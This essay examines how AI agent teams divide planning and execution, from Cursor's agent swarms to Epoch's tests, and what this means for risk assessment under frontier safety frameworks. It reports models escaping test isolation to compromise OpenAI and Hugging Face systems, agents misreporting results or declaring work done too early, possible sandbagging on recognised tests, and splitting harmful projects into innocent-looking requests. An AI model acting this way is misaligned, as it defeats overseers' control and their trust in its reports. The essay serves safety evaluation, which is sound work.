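Cursor then tried several kinds of planner, according to Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*. The first wrote the whole plan before the work began, but the system then had trouble adjusting to new problems. Next, a single lead agent planned, handed out tasks, reviewed code and merged the results. It had too many jobs, and it stopped at random, did the work itself instead of delegating it, and declared the project finished too early.

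In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide it again. Workers carry out single tasks without talking to each other, and each one sends its planner a report that includes concerns, surprises and departures from the plan. These reports partly address Newman's objection, because the planner can create new tasks in response to what a worker discovers.

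Using this design, agents worked on a web browser for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code. At first, an integrator checked and merged every change, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Cursor removed it and let the workers resolve conflicts themselves. The engineers also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors, because one small mistake could halt the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it. Errors stayed at a low, steady level, and Lin suggests having an agent clean up a copy of the code before each release.

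Nobody intervened once the week-long run had started, but Cursor's engineers revised the instructions between runs. When told to implement the standards for web pages, the agents spent their time on obscure features. They neglected speed until the engineers asked for it and enforced time limits. An early version of the browser had an architecture that could not have been extended into a full browser, and Lin blames the initial specification. He concludes that "taste, judgement, and direction came from humans".

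The agents could also recover from large changes of plan. In a later run, they reorganised the browser into many separate packages. This broke the code badly, but they had it working again within days. A mistake like the payroll program's salary format would therefore take a group of agents less time to fix than it would take people, as long as no data had been lost.

Cursor also used agents to migrate its own product from one programming framework to another over three weeks. The agents added 266,000 lines of code and deleted 193,000. The result passed Cursor's automatic checks, but people still had to review it carefully.

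### Rebuilding a database from its manual

Cursor later tested whether agents could work without ready-made tests. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026) describes how the agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, with no internet access, no copy of the program and no test suite. Cursor graded their work on a suite of millions of database queries that the agents didn't know about.

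Cursor ran its old scaffold and an improved one with the same models and time limit. After four hours, databases built with the new scaffold answered 73% to 85% of the queries correctly, compared with 11% to 77% for the old one. All four model combinations that Cursor tried with the new scaffold eventually reached 100%.

The old scaffold's problems were largely in planning and integration. Planners that had no information about each other built the same thing twice, and one run created three packages for handling queries. That run had more than 70,000 conflicts between agents' changes before Cursor paused it in its second hour, while the new scaffold had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. With Claude Fable 5 as planner, both scaffolds eventually passed the whole test suite, but the old one produced 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908.

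To address these problems, Cursor's new rules required planners to make design decisions themselves instead of passing them down, and to ensure that no two branches of the project decided the same question. Planners recorded decisions in shared documents, and code that depended on a decision had to refer to its document. Cursor also brought back a specialist for part of the integration, a neutral agent that resolved conflicting changes. Other agents reviewed the work, some seeing everything a worker had done and some only the code.

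Both scaffolds used the same models, so the improvement came from the rules, which Cursor's engineers had learned from months of watching agents fail. As with the crowdsourcing workflows, the system's designers supplied part of the planning skill. But these rules aren't specific to databases, so Cursor can reuse them on other projects.

In the same experiment, the workers cost $411 when Claude Opus 4.8 planned and Cursor's cheaper model, Composer 2.5, did the work. They cost $9,373 when GPT-5.5 did both jobs, with similar quality. Lin concludes that a large task needs the most capable models only at a few moments, such as the original split and the main design decisions. The results fit that view but don't establish it, because Cursor didn't try a weak planner with strong workers. Composer 2.5 also isn't a weak model; The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle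 most coding* puts its benchmark scores level with GPT-5.5's.

*Cursor Agent Swarms*, a page on a personal website, adds that Cursor tested its own product on a single task and that the result favours a model Cursor sells. The models had probably also seen SQLite's public source code in training, so they may have known a good way to divide such a program before reading the manual.

| Project | Who chose the subtasks | Who combined the results | Checks | What people did |
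|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's software projects | Agents | Agents | Tests and benchmarks | Wrote instructions for 1–2 hours, gave reminders |
| C compiler | Each agent for itself | Each agent merged its own work | Public test suites, comparison with GCC | Built the tests, found a way to split the Linux task |
| Cursor's browser | A root planner and subplanners | Workers | Planners reading workers' reports, time limits | Designed the scaffold, revised the instructions between runs |
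| SQLite | Planners | Workers, with a neutral agent for conflicts | Reviewing agents, a hidden test suite for grading | Designed the scaffold, looked for cheating afterwards |

### How much of the plan is in the tests

The commenter who compared such agents to a relay of newcomers was describing projects where a test suite and an existing program replace most of the planning. In the C compiler project, test suites replaced most of the planning until the agents tried to compile Linux.

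An exact goal isn't enough by itself. "Linux must compile and run" is a strict test, but it's a single one, so 16 agents couldn't divide the work. They needed many small tests that failed for different reasons, which Carlini created by compiling some of the files with GCC. Tests also give little guidance on how to structure the code, so a project can pass all of them and still be several times longer than it should be.

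The commenter had predicted mistakes in whatever the tests didn't cover, and code that is hard to maintain. The compiler's faults fit this prediction quite well, since its test suites mainly checked whether programs gave the right results rather than how fast they ran. Missing tests may not fully explain the faults, because Carlini had assigned separate agents to work on speed and code design.

In the SQLite experiment, the manual took the place of the tests. It described almost everything the finished program should do, and its chapters suggested ways to divide the work. Willison similarly argues in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that browsers are easier to build than they look because test suites for web standards already exist.

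The payroll rewrite is also a favourable case, because the old program still runs and the company's past payslips can serve as tests. If the company has paid 5,000 people every month for ten years, it has 600,000 payslips to reproduce. The tests would eventually show a wrong pension payment for an employee hired on 29 February, even if nobody had written down the odd rule for that case. The records also include back pay, so a test for it would fail from the first day. But agents that start with the easiest tests might not look at that failure until 27 modules depended on the wrong salary format. The records contain the information a planner needs, but someone still has to look at the hard cases early.

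Newer projects mostly copy something that already exists. The Decoder reports that 64 copies of a prerelease version of Fable 5 did most of the work of rewriting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in another language. They produced more than a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000. Willison describes a large group of agents making 29,684 changes in three weeks to an official imitation of Amazon's cloud services. The imitation lets developers test software without paying for the real services, which define what it should do.

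The Decoder cites a study from late 2025 in which 68% of the agents that companies had put to work took no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

### Teams against single agents on the same budget

None of these projects included a fair comparison with a single agent doing all the work. Kim, Gu and colleagues made that comparison on smaller tasks in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They ran 260 combinations of model, task and organisation on six benchmarks, and gave teams and single agents the same tools, instructions and amount of computation. Agents in independent teams worked separately, and the system pooled their answers. Agents in decentralised teams exchanged messages directly, those in centralised teams communicated through a coordinating agent, and those in hybrid teams did both.

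On financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a question separately, a centralised team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On web browsing, decentralised teams scored 9.2% higher. But on PlanCraft, a planning test based on crafting items in Minecraft, every kind of team scored lower than a single agent, by 39% to 70%, and independent teams did worst. These percentages are relative to the single agent's score, so a 70% fall would take a score of 50 down to 15.

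In PlanCraft, each step changes what the agent can do next. A single agent retains all its earlier steps, while a team has to compress that history into messages and use part of its budget to read and write them. Using a team also tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already scored above about 45%, because there was less to gain and the coordination overhead was the same.

Central checking limited the damage from mistakes. The researchers estimate that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised teams, where the coordinator could catch an error before it reached the final answer. Carlini's agents had no coordinator, but they all had to pass the same tests, which did some of the same checking. This may be why they managed without a planner when Cursor's first agents could not.

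The equal budgets make the comparison fair but less relevant to long projects, because people usually split a project in order to put more labour into it. Greenblatt's cap for a decomposed time horizon allows 100 times the normal amount of labour. The benchmark tasks were also short enough for one agent to remember what it had done, unlike building a million-line browser. The results therefore show that splitting a tightly linked task hurts performance at a fixed budget, but not whether a larger budget could make up for the loss.

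The researchers' statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, though it correctly predicted the best kind of team for 87% of held-out cases. They also found similar preferences in newer models. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) supports the idea that coordination takes more work as teams grow. On web development tasks, each agent used the least text in teams of about eight and more in larger teams. Text use doesn't measure speed or quality, so a larger team could still be worth having if it finished sooner or did better work.

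### Work without a ready-made test

If tests and existing programs supply much of the planning, agents should do worse on work that has neither. Epoch AI tested this on its own staff's jobs. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work if a person had submitted it.

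The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A person could have corrected the setting in a minute, but an agent working alone that made this mistake early in a research project might have spent weeks following up a false result.

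Newer models improved on this, but in November Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. Choosing what to do next in a long project takes similar judgement. But Epoch graded finished work and didn't test planning separately, so a model might do badly on these tasks and still divide up a software project well.

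Agents did even worse on Epoch's test of invention. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes agents that had to find a new way to train AI models, and compares their results with those of a method that human researchers had recently published. The agents could measure their progress and spend thousands of dollars on computing, but their best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains. Being able to check the results was therefore not enough when the task also needed a new idea, as Greenblatt had found with his AI research project.

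Inside AI companies, people still direct much of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both can be true, since agents can speed up a project a great deal while people keep choosing its direction. The 88% also covers both a planner's work, such as telling an agent which bug to fix next, and an executor's, such as rewriting a faulty function.

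## Measuring planner and executor competence separately in risk assessments

How much harm an AI could cause depends partly on who does the planning. A person who misuses AI can supply the plan and needs only capable executors. An AI that pursues a long project without human direction must also make a plan or find one. A model that carries out subtasks well but plans badly could therefore be dangerous when a competent criminal directs it, but much less dangerous on its own.

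OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, already has one set of safeguards against malicious users who cause harm with a model's help and another against misaligned models that cause harm autonomously. A misaligned model is one that doesn't reliably do what its developers intend.

In practice, the two overlap. Not every malicious user is a good planner. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for AI that helps people with basic technical training to make known kinds of weapon, and another for AI that lets a well-resourced team do without a world-leading specialist. A beginner may need the AI's plan as much as its labour. A good planner can split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. A model that refuses harmful requests might then carry out every piece, and only someone who looked at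 the requests together would notice the harm.

AI can also choose part of a plan when people have set the task. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident during internal cybersecurity tests of models with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls that isolated them and compromised some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, so they apparently chose part of the plan themselves.

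### What the safety frameworks measure

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that sets capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. None of their thresholds for autonomy or AI research measures planning separately. A model could reach some of these thresholds while people still do all the planning, but it would have to do at least some of the planning itself to reach others.

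| Threshold | What it requires | Could people still do the planning? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research, first test | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | No |
| Anthropic, automated research, second test | AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Yes |
| Google, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Yes |
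| Google, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Not within the team |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | As useful as giving every researcher a skilled engineering assistant | Yes |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time | No for the agent, yes for the speed |
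| OpenAI, long-range autonomy | A long series of actions, enough for severe harm, without human direction | No |

The last row isn't yet a full threshold. OpenAI lists long-range autonomy as a research category, which it studies but doesn't track as closely as the others.

The thresholds based on speed are useful because they don't depend on how people and AI divide the work, but they could be crossed well before AI can plan research. OpenAI says in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* that it is building an automated AI researcher and looking for ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop. If those people choose the projects and AI does the rest, progress might double in speed while AI is still weak at planning. An assessor who saw only the speed couldn't tell how much of the speedup would remain without those people.

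The frameworks also differ in what they count as "the AI". Anthropic mostly writes about "AI systems" when describing dangers, but its first test for automated research concerns what "our models" could do. OpenAI sets its thresholds for models and evaluates them with the best scaffolds available. It also covers agentic systems, including important ones it uses only internally. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says evaluators should add suitable scaffolding and computation. Google expects faster AI research to come from systems of models built into workflows, not from a model alone.

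Testing with a good scaffold is sensible, since a real attacker would use one. But because a scaffold like Cursor's contains some of its programmers' planning, a high score shows only that the model and scaffold together are dangerous. It doesn't show whether the model could plan as well with a scaffold it had written itself.

OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks come closest to describing a planner. A model reaches the Critical level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a new attack strategy given only a high-level goal. The second condition covers planning and execution together, so a model that fails it could be weak at either.

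In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach this level. The reasons match the first condition, since Astra can find and exploit flaws "without a person guiding each step" when it has the right tools. A person might still choose the target and decide what to do after the break-in. The thresholds may soon change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version was in preparation.

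To meet its legal duties, OpenAI also publishes the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a summary of the safety framework it maintains under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It applies to what EU law calls general-purpose models with systemic risk. The document sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers, based on the model's ability to deceive and the difficulty of the work it can do, from "complex, multi-step tasks" to projects it executes better than the most expert humans. Plans appear only in an example for the top tier, a model that avoids detection while "operating detailed, multi-step plans". A model could operate such a plan without having made it. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the parts about self-improvement.

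Outside testers' results can also mix planning with execution. According to Forkast, a trade news site, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra could carry out supply-chain attacks in simulations, including writing malicious code, inventing identities and getting the code into shared software. This would be evidence of planning if Astra received only a goal, and mainly of execution if its instructions listed the steps. Testers could report which kind of instructions they gave without running any more tests.

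### Four versions of the same project

To separate the roles, an assessor could run the same projects four times, with a person or an AI as planner and people or AIs as executors. Each run would follow the same steps:

1. The planner reads the project brief, chooses the subtasks and writes instructions for each.
2. Each executor sees only those instructions and whatever material the planner attaches.
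3. Executors return their work with notes on anything unexpected, and the planner revises the plan.
4. The planner decides how to combine the results and assigns repairs as new subtasks.
5. Graders who don't know who filled which role judge the finished project.

All four versions need the same tools and the same limit on labour. Each also needs different people, because someone who has already planned a payroll rewrite will plan it better the second time.

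Suppose the projects succeeded at these rates. The figures are invented.

| | Human executors | AI executors |
|---|---|---|
| Human planner | 85% | 70% |
| AI planner | 40% | 30% |

Replacing the human planner with an AI lowers the score by 45 points when people carry out the work and by 40 when AIs do. Replacing the human executors with AIs lowers it by 15 points under a human planner and by 10 under an AI planner, so planning is the bottleneck. Improving only the executors to human level would raise the score of the AI working alone from 30% to 40%, while improving only the planner to that level would raise it to 70%.

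The table also gives separate figures for the two kinds of risk. A malicious person who plans well would be in the top right cell, at 70%, and an AI acting without direction would be in the bottom right, at 30%. To cover less capable people, the assessor could add a row with beginners as planners. If beginners with AI executors managed only 20%, AI planning would add to the risk of misuse too, because beginners would do better by letting the AI plan.

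With AI in both roles, the success rate was 30% (bottom right cell). It would have been 25% if the two losses added up, and 33% if each replacement cut success by a fixed proportion. The result lies between these figures, so nothing suggests that the AI planner and the AI executors work together unusually well or badly.

Previous tests on language models varied the planner and the executor separately, but mostly on short tasks and without people in both roles. OpenAI and other developers could collect some of the missing data with little effort by logging who chose each subtask in ordinary work. Google already plans to use information about how much AI is speeding up its research as evidence about its thresholds. That information would be more useful if Google recorded people's planning and execution separately.

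### How the results could mislead

Planners adapt to their executors. A person might write "handle leap days sensibly", which is enough for an experienced colleague but not for an agent that has never seen the payroll program. An AI planner might write twenty pages that an agent reads in seconds and a person skims. Such mismatches would lower the scores in both mixed cells. Suppose AI in both roles had scored 60% instead of 30%. Replacing the human planner would then lower the score by 45 points with human executors but only 10 with AI executors, so no single number could describe how well the AI plans. AI executors would also do better than people under an AI planner. Giving each planner some practice with both kinds of executor would show how much of this pattern came from unfamiliarity.

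Steering an executor mid-task can cause a similar problem. OpenAI says its models before GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated a message sent during a task as a new goal and lost track of the original request. With such an executor, a human planner who often revised the plan might do worse than one who left it alone. Success under human planners would then fall as corrections increased. Harder projects also need more corrections, so the assessor has to compare projects of similar difficulty.

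A project can also come with much of its plan already written, in a test suite like the C compiler's or a manual like SQLite's. Such material might raise the AI planner's scores from 40% and 30% to 75% and 60% while leaving the human planner's unchanged. The planning gap would shrink to about ten points, and an assessor might conclude that the AI plans almost as well as a person. Rerunning the projects without the tests or the manual would reveal the difference, because the AI planner's scores would fall much further than the human's.

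Both versions matter for risk. An AI acting alone can search for a ready-made plan, such as a published account of an earlier attack or an existing program to copy. The score with such material estimates what the AI could do where a plan exists, and the score without it is an estimate for new kinds of projects.

An engineer who receives a bad instruction from an AI planner will often do the sensible thing instead, without recording it. The bottom left cell then measures the engineer's planning as well as the AI's. In the invented results, these repairs might account for the whole gap between 40% and 30%, and the AI executors might be no worse than people at following instructions. The assessor could test this by having some engineers follow their instructions literally and seeing whether the 40% drops.

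The staff who run the test can also help, as Greenblatt and Carlini did with their agents. If they don't record this help, the AI planner gets the credit. Unattended repeats would then score lower than the original runs, and runs would succeed more often during office hours than overnight.

Models also plan while they execute. An AI executor that receives a vague subtask divides it up itself, and agents often depart from plans given to them only as text. The 70% success rate for a human planner with AI executors may therefore depend on a good deal of AI planning. To check this, the assessor could also give a single agent the whole project without a plan. If the agent alone reached 65%, the human plan would be adding only five points. The assessor could also vary the size of the subtasks. If the success rate hardly fell when the planner assigned week-long subtasks instead of two-hour ones,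 the executors would be doing most of the planning within each subtask.

That result would contradict the AI planner's low score, and the instructions to the planner might explain the difference. Some models might plan well when they can see the code but badly when they have to write everything down for somebody else. For a large group of agents, the skill that matters is writing plans others can follow.

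### How many projects the test needs

Long projects are expensive, so an assessor would probably have only a few. Comparing the two mixed cells identifies the bottleneck, because the gap between them equals the average loss from replacing the planner minus the average loss from replacing the executors. In the invented results, that gap is 30 points. With 20 projects in each cell, the 95% margin of error is about 29 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 60. With 80 projects in each cell, the range would be about 15 to 45. Using the same projects in every cell narrows these margins somewhat, because differences in project difficulty then affect all the cells similarly.

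If each project takes people 100 hours, including 20 for planning, the four versions need 200 hours of human work. Eighty projects would then take 16,000 hours, or eight person-years. Running only the two mixed versions would halve the hours, but the assessor could no longer check whether planners and executors suit each other.

Even a 100-hour test covers only two and a half weeks of work. The salary-format mistake in the payroll rewrite took nine months to appear, so no test of this length would catch it. An assessor could run projects of 10, 30 and 100 hours and see whether the loss from using an AI planner grows. Losses of 10, 25 and 40 points would suggest that a year-long project would go even worse. A steady loss would be weaker evidence that it would not. With few projects at each length, the apparent trend would probably change from one batch to the next.

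### What a short time horizon shows

A short time horizon for a single agent is good evidence that the agent, in that scaffold, seldom completes longer tasks of the same kind by itself, but weak evidence about what a person could do with it. In the invented example, an assessor who tested only AI in both roles would see 30% success and correctly conclude that the projects were beyond the AI's 50% horizon. But a competent person with the same AI would succeed 70% of the time.

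The horizon estimate is also too uncertain to support a safety claim on its own. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. An assessor arguing that a model can't do something should use the upper end of the interval.

A 50% success rate is also far higher than an attacker may need. If an AI failed all 20 projects in a test, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. At that rate, five independent attempts would give better than even odds of at least one success. Bringing the upper limit down to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row. Repeated attempts on a single target may help less than this suggests, because failed attempts may alert the victim and METR's agents failed some tasks every time.

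Some harm needs little planning. An AI working inside a company could weaken a security check in a few minutes, and Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems concerns sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. A poor score on 100-hour projects provides hardly any evidence about whether an AI could carry out such sabotage.

A claim of low risk from misuse would therefore need tests with a capable human planner, a good scaffold, several attempts and tasks relevant to the harm in question. A claim of low risk from an AI acting alone would need tests of both one agent and many agents working together, with a generous labour limit and ready-made plans available. In both cases the assessor has to consider whether the model did its best, because a model that recognises a test might plan badly on purpose. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found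 signs of such recognition in 41.1% of Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length.

Good behaviour in short tests isn't enough either. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. Pre-deployment evaluations had missed these failures, and OpenAI paused access while it built new evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

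Inability is also only one argument for low risk. OpenAI lists four others for low misalignment risk: the model has good values, it follows instructions, people and other AIs oversee it effectively, and it lacks the access it would need to cause harm. A low planning score supports none of these. A developer that relies on inability should say so, because that argument could fail as soon as a better planner becomes available. Someone could use another company's model as that planner.

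The burden of proof also matters. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, before it had settled whether the model had them. Under the same standard, a developer without a good planning test would have to assume that its model can plan. A wrong assumption would be expensive, which would give developers a reason to pay for the eight person-years.

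Outsiders would need to check the results. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that, in the GPT-5.5 system card, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework of that name, finds that it still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability. Access is improving, though. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations would begin assessing its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site. Assessors with such access could also read the logs of long internal projects and count how often a person rather than a model decided what to do next.
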